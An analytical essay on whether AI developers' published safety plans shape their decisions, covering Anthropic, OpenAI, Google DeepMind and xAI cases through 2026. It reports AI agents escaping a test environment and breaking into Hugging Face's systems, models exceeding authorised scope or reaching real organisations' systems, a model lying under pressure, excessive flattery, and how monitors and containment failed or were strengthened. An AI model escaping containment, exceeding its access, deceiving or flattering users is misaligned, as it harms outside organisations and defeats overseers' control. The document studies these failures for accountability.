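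| OpenAI adds cyber safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Yes | Yes for cyberattack, no for autonomy | Fear of misuse by criminals | The plan, in part |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June 2026 | No | Not applicable | None needed | Judgement |
| OpenAI pauses some work on GPT-6 Astra and restricts its release, August and September 2026 | Yes | Yes | The attack on Hugging Face in July | The plan and the attack |
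| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Not clearly | Unknown | Earlier incidents | Mostly judgement |
| Anthropic delays its next training run, November 2026 | No | Not applicable | Politics and publicity | Judgement |
| Anthropic tries a 14-day wait before using new models in research, November 2026 | No | Not applicable | Politics and publicity | Judgement |

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with the ASL-3 safeguards that its policy required for a model that could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, which was enough to require the safeguards under its policy at the time, although the company had not established that the model had it. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, chief scientist Jared Kaplan told TIME that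 a user could try to make a more dangerous version of the flu, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible".

The rule was much older than the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy, from September 2023, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In October 2024, seven months before the release, Anthropic also published a non-binding description of the safeguards it was already building. It planned four layers of protection against misuse:

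- limits on access, with exceptions for vetted partners
- classifiers that screen requests and responses in real time
- slower classifiers that examine conversations more closely afterwards
- a procedure for finding and repairing new jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards

To protect the weights, it planned to require more than one person to approve access, allow only trusted software on staff computers, and plant fake weights that would reveal an intruder.

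This lead time is strong evidence for the plan's influence. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready, a pledge it has since dropped. So in 2024, a manager who cared only about launch dates had a reason to fund filters that no current model needed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls this kind of "forcing function" a past success of the policy.

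Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as its stronger model, but under the older ASL-2 standard. This makes the rival explanations less convincing. The company had the same lawyers, press coverage and reputation to consider for both models, so a general wish to look careful would not explain why only one got the stricter safeguards. A company without a plan might also have protected its stronger model more heavily, but it would have had less reason to divide its models exactly at a published threshold.

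The safeguards cost money and annoyed customers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers found that an earlier version of the filters increased the computing power needed to run the model by about 24% and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei later said that biologists joke about how strict the company's biological safeguards are and that rivals use them as a sales argument. Delaying the launch would probably have cost much more, and Anthropic went ahead with it.

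Anthropic kept the requirement it had spent months preparing for, but dropped or reduced others that it was not ready to meet. Eight days before launching Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet. It had also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The company told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had since defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. However, it had not published the detailed warning tests that the original promise included.

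The safety roadmap Anthropic now publishes may influence engineers in a similar way. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic met the goal on October 6, almost three months early, after building an automated system and comparing its results with those of the bounties. Anthropic chose the goal, judged the result and had a commercial reason to want better filters, so the roadmap may only have recorded work the company would have done anyway.

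### OpenAI's two "High" ratings

OpenAI's decision about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, resembles Anthropic's decision about Opus 4. The revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required safeguards before OpenAI deployed a model with "High" ability in biology. In June, the company said it expected upcoming models to reach that level. When it launched ChatGPT agent on July 17, it treated the product as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

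OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations about biology, and set up a process for banning users who tried to misuse it. It began releasing ChatGPT agent to paying customers on the day it announced the product, so the threshold apparently led to engineering work and some refused requests rather than a long delay. This case is harder to interpret than Opus 4 because Anthropic had announced its own biological safeguards eight weeks earlier, and OpenAI would have looked careless without something similar.

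OpenAI again prepared before it announced a rating for GPT-5.3-Codex. In December 2025, it said it would plan as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex two months later, it had safeguards against misuse ready. These safeguards inconvenienced professional security researchers.

The same release shows that a company can limit a plan's effect by deciding which of its conditions have been met. The evidence was inconclusive on both cyberattack capability and long-range autonomy, and the latter is at issue in the California complaint. OpenAI acted only on the threshold for which it had already built safeguards, much as Anthropic had done with Opus 4.

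### Mythos, Astra and cyberattack

Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research, but none for cyberattack. The company still delayed the general release of its first Mythos models because of their ability to break into computers. Constantin reports that Anthropic had the models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei wrote that by waiting, the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

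No capability threshold required the four-month delay. Anthropic judged that the model was dangerous and could be released more safely later. The delay is good evidence that the company will give up money for safety, but it weakens the case that a company needs a written threshold to do so.

OpenAI's plan does have a cyber threshold, so its GPT-6 Astra model is a useful comparison. The 2025 framework requires safeguards for a model at "High" only before deployment. A model at "Critical", the highest level, also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the standard. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and it paused internal work that did not meet its strengthened controls. It later designated Astra Critical and released it with restricted access to its cyber abilities.

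OpenAI might have restricted Astra's release even without a threshold, since Anthropic did much the same with Mythos without one. The pause in internal work is better evidence that the plan had an effect. Customers couldn't see that work, and a company concerned only with public misuse could have continued it and restricted the release. The rule also predicts the difference between Astra and GPT-5.3-Codex, for which OpenAI took precautions at release rather than during development.

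But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier, and any developer would tighten control over models it was still testing after an incident like that. The rule required almost the same response, so public evidence can't show whether the rule or the incident led OpenAI to act. OpenAI also paused only the work that fell short of its new controls, whereas the framework refers to halting further development. An outsider would need to know which projects stopped, for how long, and who decided that the others were safe enough to continue.

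The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is a less clear example of a decision that followed a threshold. OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Inc. Russia reports that on November 18 OpenAI attributed the delay to needing more time to bring the model up to its internal safety standards. A model that exceeds its instructions is dangerous at any level of skill, so a capability threshold does not obviously determine when to release it. OpenAI's plan does discuss safeguards against misalignment, and its staff may have relied on that part of the plan. The company gave up a scheduled product, but it did not publicly connect that decision to a clause that an outsider could have read beforehand.

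### When a model came close

Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 is mixed evidence that companies behave differently as models approach a threshold. Its policy at the time required it to identify the main risks from misaligned models, and explain how it had reduced them, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

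The company did part of what crossing the threshold would have required, and the model stayed on the market. It had made the promise to avoid relying entirely on an uncertain judgement, which is a sensible use of a threshold. But it replaced the threshold two weeks later, so readers can't easily tell whether its models have come closer to being dangerous or the new threshold is set at a different level.

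According to Google's April 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model passed an "alert threshold" for cyberattack, a score that Google DeepMind sets below the capability threshold as an early warning. The company concluded that a later version might reach the capability threshold within months. It said it responded by testing cyber abilities more often and speeding up work on safeguards, and it kept the model available. If it made both changes, the alert changed engineering practice without affecting a release, but the company published no dates or test schedules that would let outsiders confirm this.

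A threshold can also be so loose that approaching it doesn't change a company's decisions. In August 2025, xAI's plan allowed deployment only if a model lied in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it believes when a user puts it under pressure. In its model cards, xAI reported a rate of 43% for Grok 4 and 49% for one version of Grok 4.1, which it released that November. The newer model lied more often on this test but still complied with the plan, so a manager could have used the threshold to justify the release to anyone who objected to the trend. Meta has published fewer details of this kind, so the effect of its thresholds is harder to trace.

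These cases also show why it is hard to attribute safety tests to published plans. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major developers already test their models before release and would be "insane" not to. If he is right, plans mostly affect which tests staff run and what happens after a bad result. Google DeepMind's alert could affect both, but xAI's limit seems to have affected neither.

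### The training delay of November 2026

According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026 that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Smaller research projects continued.

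The company said it was using the time to move staff to safety and related work. In recent months it had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and it was moving more than 100 others. It said it had also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was revising the data and exercises it uses in training.

As a trial, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make its successors more capable. During the wait, staff may still use the model for safety and security research if they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Amodei wants to give people time to study each model before Anthropic uses it to help build the next one.

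Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July, includes neither the minimum delay before training nor the waiting period before research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the company's steps voluntary and hopes to "formalize" them over time. In September, he had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "over the last few months" he had become convinced that safety work needed time to catch up with the models' abilities. His account suggests that the steps came from a new judgement rather than an existing rule.

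The policy promises to delay development only when Anthropic has a clear lead, and Amodei's argument suggests that it had none. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times article, reported in the week of the share offering that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If that part was the threshold for automated research, the policy would have required stronger arguments and perhaps an outside review, and it might have influenced the decision to delay, but it would not have prescribed six weeks or 14 days. The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks a pause is wise,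 so both a voluntary delay and training on schedule would have been consistent with it.

The plan may have had more influence on how staff used the delay. Its roadmap already included ambitious security projects and systematic tests of alignment, and staff spent the extra weeks on those areas. A company without such a roadmap might have spent longer deciding what to do.

How much the delay slowed Anthropic is also uncertain. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of lost progress would equal twelve weeks at the earlier pace. The real loss should be smaller, because research continued and the computers reserved for pretraining could do other work. If Anthropic was short of computing power for customers, postponing a large training run would even have helped. Outsiders don't know its schedule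 well enough to rule this out.

Some other explanations for the delay are easier to assess. Business Standard reports that Amodei denied he was responding to a security incident or a credible concern that one had occurred. Publicity may have played a part. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that he announced the delay in an essay calling for new laws, soon after midterm elections that had made such laws more likely. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. But Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* had already mentioned the delay in its account of an Axios investigation published on November 24, so it is less likely that Anthropic arranged the delay just to support the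 essay.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, after falling the week before. Investors did not obviously punish the company, but one day's price change isn't enough to tell what they thought of the delay.

According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models because they had not met the standards it considered necessary, and limited the internal use of another while testing continued. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling these "costly delays". The company had still released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. If Anthropic published the standards that the postponed models failed, readers could judge whether those standards came from its safety plan.

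The measures are hard to check. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but he did not say what progress would be enough. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successor, at least four times as long as Anthropic's own two-week trial. The trial may change little if staff would have spent two weeks testing the model anyway.

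Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz points out that he does not explain how the company would find out. A published threshold should specify this before the company has a model it badly wants to train. The November delay shows that Anthropic's leaders can slow down without such a rule, but it gives outsiders little basis for predicting when they will do so again.

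### What staff say

Staff who have argued over launches could provide evidence that public documents lack. Most of those who have spoken describe pressure to launch, and few describe developers following their safety plans despite that pressure.

The most detailed account concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, five months after publishing its draft framework. In July, The Washington Post reported that the safety team had felt pressed to finish its tests in about a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. If the report is accurate, the plan led staff to run tests but gave them little power over the release date.

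Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI far more capable than people, resigned in the same week as the GPT-4o launch. He wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He criticized the company's general priorities and did not allege a breach of the framework. His complaint shows that a company can have a safety plan and still have a weak safety culture, but it doesn't show how often staff tried to use the plan.

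A year later, former employees of several companies described similar pressure to CNBC, in an article published by NBC Los Angeles as *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products*. The article also reports that OpenAI released a model in April 2025 after expert testers said its behaviour felt "off", and that the company later called this "the wrong call". The model flattered users excessively, a fault the severe-risk thresholds did not cover. The testers had a sound objection but no rule to support it, and the theory of support for safety staff would predict that this put them in a weak position.

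By late 2026, the disagreement had spread to whether to train stronger models at all. Axios interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, some thought the most powerful internal models were too dangerous to release, and some wanted to stop new training. Employees feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

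Amodei confirmed part of this account six days later, when he disclosed the postponed releases in his essay. Staff concerns and company decisions were therefore aligned, at least at Anthropic. But the objections IBTimes UK reports are about losing control of the models and commercial pressure, and it describes no argument that was settled by citing a threshold. This is weak evidence against the idea that plans give safety staff more influence, because people talking to a journalist about an urgent danger have little reason to discuss a plan's clauses.

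Testimony is also biased, because people who lose an argument are more likely to resign or call a reporter than people who win one. An employee who persuaded a manager to delay a launch may have signed an agreement not to discuss it. Better evidence may already exist inside Anthropic. Staff there can report suspected breaches of the plan, and since February 2026 they have also been able to ask informally whether something would be a breach. The board receives quarterly updates on the reports. If Anthropic published how many questions and reports it received each year, and how many led staff to change a test, safeguard or launch date, outsiders could see whether employees use the plan.

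### The decisions companies announce

Companies prefer to publicise decisions that make them look careful. In October 2026, Amodei answered a critic, Nathan Calvin of Encode, with a list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises the list, which includes the biological filters, the delay of Mythos, support for SB 53 and export controls, a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and Anthropic's long safety reports.

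Only two of the nine items on the list, the filters and the delay of Mythos, restricted what users could do with a model or when they could get it. Of these, only the filters followed a capability threshold in the company's plan. The list is good evidence that Anthropic makes sacrifices for reasons other than profit, but there is little in it to show that the thresholds led to them.

Calvin's own list included Anthropic's agreements to buy about $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and its decision to drop the pledge to pause. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's nine decisions were costly, but thinks that other considerations forced several of them, in ways the public could not see. Neither list was a fair sample, since each man chose examples that supported his argument.

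*Illustration 10.* Suppose 20 of a developer's models come close to a threshold. The developer takes the cautious course with eight of them and goes ahead with the other 12. It announces six of the cautious decisions, and journalists discover two of the decisions to go ahead.

| | Took the cautious course | Went ahead | Share that were cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 8 | 12 | 40% |
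| Decisions the public knows about | 6 | 2 | 75% |

The public would think the developer was cautious three-quarters of the time when it was cautious less than half the time, and more announcements of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

Anthropic's current policy reduces this problem a little. Each risk report must discuss any decision since the previous report to start using a significantly riskier model inside the company, and whether that decision still looks reasonable. It must also describe notable departures from the safeguards in the previous report and any roadmap goal the company failed to meet. Anthropic must disclose these things even when they are unflattering, but it decides which models and departures qualify. The policy does not require a list of models that came close to a threshold and went ahead without new safeguards. If Anthropic published such a list, with test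 dates and the reasons for each decision, researchers could compare models just above a threshold with those just below it, as they could once with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

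## What changed after the safety incidents of 2026

Between April and September 2026, models that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were training or testing reached computer systems that should have been closed to them. These incidents are a fairer test of a developer's safety plan than the cautious decisions it chooses to announce, because the developer doesn't control when incidents happen.

### The plans on the day of each failure

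The most serious incident was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws and had switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability. According to OpenAI, agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13 while looking for solutions to the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

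About six weeks earlier, on May 28, OpenAI had published its legal compliance plan, the Frontier Governance Framework. The framework lists loss of control as a severe risk, and its definition includes a model that evades its developer's controls or does something that would be theft if a person did it. Agents in OpenAI's training runs had already reached the internet without permission two days before publication.

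The plan's coverage of models was weaker than its list of risks. It applied to OpenAI's externally deployed models but only "in some cases" to internal ones, so OpenAI could argue that it did not cover a research prototype under test. The older Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level.

OpenAI had also promised continuous monitoring of the environments that hold its frontier models. A security tool raised alerts, so the company may have literally kept this promise. But it had better monitors, which check a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it already used these monitors on many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

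Staff missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, a team noticed an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, an alert led responders to the cyber evaluation, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the evaluations two days later. In its plan, OpenAI had promised that staff would assess and escalate incidents, but either the plan gave on-call staff no clear rule for stopping a test or they didn't apply one.

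Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that an outside testing environment had internet access by mistake, while the prompts told Claude it had none. In three incidents Anthropic disclosed on July 30, Claude models running without their usual cyber safeguards gained access to real organisations' systems. The earliest occurred in April, and Anthropic did not notice it for about three months, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office. The company began checking its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

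Anthropic's safety plan covered misalignment, and its public roadmap had set the goal of ensuring that its models "do not autonomously cause harm". The company was also monitoring its employees' coding agents. But it usually checked only a sample of evaluation records after the evaluations had run, and it gave the least attention to evaluations run by other companies.

Anthropic's own pre-release tests also failed. In a later analysis, the company conceded that they "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". This is a bigger problem for safety plans than a gap in coverage, because a company can close a gap by adding a sentence to its plan, whereas a threshold is useless if the tests behind it miss the danger. The breaches weaken the evidence for Anthropic's "very low" rating of misalignment risk at the time, but they don't refute it, because they were far from catastrophic.

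Meta disclosed a similar failure in early August. A model it was developing hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured its internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. Meta had not released the model, so a plan that took effect only at release would not have covered it. Two developers had now had the same kind of accident at an outside tester, which suggests that they had not checked closely enough how testers secured their equipment.

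Safety plans may have made such accidents more likely. The early plans described in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* call for tests that draw out a model's full abilities. These tests can be riskier than ordinary use because staff remove safeguards and let the model keep trying for a long time. Developers would probably run some of these tests without a plan. Still, a plan that requires one should also state how staff will contain the model.

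### What the companies changed

OpenAI received another security alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours later. Over the following weeks, the company rebuilt much of its research infrastructure and extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires the company to monitor any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol that uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitors need about 20% as much computing power as the model activity they check.

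Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also set conditions for outsiders who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. These testers should cut off internet access by default, verify this before every evaluation, and confirm that each task has a solution. Impossible tasks had contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its evaluation, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

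Some of the largest changes came before Anthropic knew about any breach. In April, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also froze changes to its reinforcement-learning exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the exercises for faults. Anthropic explains that its models had become attractive to well-resourced attackers, its use of agents had grown, and its staff could no longer check new exercises fast enough, but it doesn't cite a capability threshold.

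OpenAI's new monitoring had a serious test on September 20, when a model used a misconfiguration to reach the internet, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to stop them. Both figures come from OpenAI, but the July figure reflects badly on the company, so the improvement is probably real.

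The company then made it harder to start or continue training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI also decided to train its frontier models using stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that the safety benefit of cutting data centres off from the internet would justify the burden for a company acting alone. By November 18, models also needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to customers, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

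*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff must link every research job that runs AI agents to an approved safety case. This may be the strictest of the new conditions. The Nimrod aircraft that crashed in 2006 also had a safety case, so the rule's value depends on whether the people who approve the documents look for faults.

| Date in 2026 | Company and change | Did an earlier published rule require it? | Source |
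|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic moves about 150 engineers and freezes changes to training exercises | None cited | Anthropic |
| July 19 to 25 | OpenAI stops the cyber evaluations, then all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the attack | It had promised to contain incidents, but not in this way | OpenAI |
| By August 31 | Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumes them; pauses higher-risk training exercises for several weeks | None cited | Anthropic |
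| Announced August 18 | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run | Only if the finding about Astra prompted it | OpenAI |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models | In part, under the monitoring rules announced in August | The Tribune |
| October | Anthropic begins limiting its newest models' access to the open internet; OpenAI announces its own restriction two weeks later | None cited | InfoCom |
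| By November 12 | OpenAI requires an approved safety case for research jobs that run agents | No, this is a new rule | Raj |

### How incidents and thresholds compare

The incidents interrupted training far more than earlier thresholds had. Those thresholds led OpenAI to put safeguards on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, but neither is known to have caused a long delay. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the August pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. Together, the August and September pauses halted some of the company's most important training for about 25 days.

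Relative to the work they cover, OpenAI's monitors need almost as much extra computing power as an early version of Anthropic's biological weapons filters did. The monitors and filters do different jobs, but thresholds in safety plans have clearly also led to engineering that takes a lot of computing power.

Changes made in response to incidents look fast partly because people start counting after the damage. OpenAI stopped the evaluations within hours of the July 19 alert, but about eight weeks after a team first noticed agents misbehaving. Anthropic, by contrast, had prepared its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before launch.

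It is also hard to tell whether the attack or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework led to the August pause. OpenAI cited both the attack and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level. Forlini writes that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at that level. OpenAI also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

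The dates make the attack the more likely cause of the two-week pause. On August 18, OpenAI described the pause as something it had already done. If the pause had ended by then, it began no later than August 4, three days before the company announced that it couldn't rule out Critical. Early test results from Astra might have prompted the pause instead, since OpenAI had been testing the model for several days before the announcement, but the attack is the simpler explanation.

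The effects of the attack and the threshold are easier to separate in the monitoring rules. OpenAI requires monitoring in training and tests for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. After its August 7 finding about Astra, it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The attack therefore seems to have led to the rule covering many models, and the threshold to the stricter rule for Astra.

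### The case that incidents drive the changes

OpenAI already had monitors that could have caught the agents. When it later tested its expanded monitoring system on a simulation of the July incident, the system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had breached Hugging Face. The company's published plan already named loss of control before the attack, but the company had not extended the monitors to these evaluations. It had also seen warning signs in May and June and let the work continue. It paused training and made monitoring compulsory only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

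Anthropic also needed outside prompting, because it searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure. On August 14, it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by the end of that month it had paused some training exercises, so its staff apparently thought more caution was needed than the plan required.

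OpenAI had already changed its research systems when it announced on August 18 that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. Six weeks later, it was still working on a framework to codify its new rules for training. This is the order to expect if companies use their plans to record lessons they have already learned. A developer without a plan would also have had strong reasons to act after such an attack, including angry partners, possible lawsuits and questions from Congress.

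### The case that plans made the response possible

In July, OpenAI already had an incident response plan, a Safety Advisory Group that assesses whether safeguards are adequate, and a board committee that oversees safety. Both groups reviewed the investigation and repairs. OpenAI also had tests that could show whether Astra was dangerous, and monitors that engineers could extend within weeks. A company that had never planned for dangerous models would have had to invent its response. OpenAI found that the cyber safeguards on its released products would have flagged the models' responses in the evaluation as unsafe. It had built at least some of those safeguards because its plan called for them.

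Responders began stopping the evaluations on July 19, a day before they found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face, so the first response also didn't depend on public embarrassment. Other responders had seen similar activity in June and let it continue, so the company may have learned something from those alerts by July.

Plans also gave outsiders a standard for judging the company. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the pause, he wrote that "we always said we would take action" if models' abilities outpaced safety work. OpenAI had published a definition of "Critical", so employees and officials could ask whether the company was doing what it had promised at that level. Without that definition, OpenAI could have called any slowdown sufficient.

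The September breach is the best evidence that written rules matter. OpenAI had published its monitoring rules a month earlier, and staff reacted within minutes when a model broke through a boundary. But the July attack had largely prompted the blog post that announced those rules. The rules also called for pausing the affected activity, whereas OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

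The attack explains the timing and size of the changes better than the plans do, though the earlier planning probably helped OpenAI make them quickly. The roles and procedures that existed in June did not stop the agents. The earlier plan assigned people to respond but gave them too little guidance on when to act. OpenAI started adding a protocol for misaligned models to its incident response plan only after the attack, with rules on when staff must escalate a warning and who can halt the work.

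An incident can still have a lasting effect if the developer writes the resulting rules into its safety plan. Otherwise, staff may forget the attack, and a rival that trains faster may tempt managers to relax the rules. If OpenAI adds the 30-minute rule to its Frontier Governance Framework, California could fine the company for breaking it, while a promise in a blog post would be harder to enforce.

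### Internal records that could settle the question

OpenAI says many of the alignment methods it applied after the attack were in development well before it. Project schedules and budgets from the spring could show whether the wider monitoring was also planned before the attack. If managers had already approved it for the autumn, citing the safety plan, the attack only brought it forward by a few months. If nobody had asked for it, or managers had rejected it as too expensive, the attack almost certainly caused the change.

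The responders' messages would show how much the plan helped them. The most useful comparison is between June 27, when on-call staff let the evaluation continue, and July 19, when responders stopped it. Investigators could check whether either group consulted a written rule and whether anyone asked for a pause but lacked the authority to order one. Minutes from late July and early August should record when the training pause began, who proposed it, and whether they cited the Astra results.

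The strongest evidence would come from breaches that harmed nobody outside the company and never became public. Such breaches pose little threat to a developer's reputation, so if staff still stop the work, a rule is more likely to be the cause. OpenAI could count how many serious alerts its monitors raised each month and how often staff paused the work within 30 minutes. Outsiders may soon see some of these records. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, assessors from Apollo Research will see flagged behaviour and records of interventions in training. If staff pause work less often as time passes after the July attack, although the rule hasn't changed, fear of another attack probably influenced them more than the rule did.

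## Who checks the plans: outside reviewers, embedded evaluators and auditors

For eleven months, nobody outside Anthropic could have known that its biological weapons filters weren't running on contractors' chats. Some outsiders can now see more. Government institutes test models before release, METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments about risk, and in October 2026 a small METR team began working inside Anthropic. How much these outsiders can establish depends mostly on what the company lets them see.

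### What each level of access can establish

Suppose Heron's developer claims that its monitors were running before staff first used the model inside the company, on June 1.

| Access | Evidence about the claim | What the reviewer still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | The company's statement, and whether its other documents contradict it | Whether the statement is true |
| A model to test | Whether the monitors catch bad behaviour on the day of the test | What was running on June 1, or on other versions of the model |
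| Internal records and staff | Logs showing when the monitors went on and when staff got access, and answers from the people responsible | Records the company withheld, and uses that nobody logged |
| Continuous presence | The launch itself, if the evaluator has already arrived, and everyday conversations with staff | Teams outside the agreed scope, and events before the evaluator arrived |

Reviewers at the first two levels would probably have missed Anthropic's filter gap. Someone testing the model as an ordinary customer would have found working filters, because the gap affected contractors. A reviewer with access to the company's logs would have found the gap only if they thought to ask about contractors.

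Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, makes a similar point about internal models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. The attack still supports the conclusion, since OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage.

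With internal records, it matters a great deal who chooses them.

*Illustration 11.* Suppose staff started 2,000 internal runs of Heron in June, and 20 of them began before the monitors were on. A reviewer who picks 100 runs at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 20. With 300 runs, the chance is about 96%. If the company picks the runs, it could leave out all 20, even if it hands over many more than 300.

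### Tests before release

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), work mostly at the second level. Developers give them early access to a model, and the two bodies try to make it do something dangerous.

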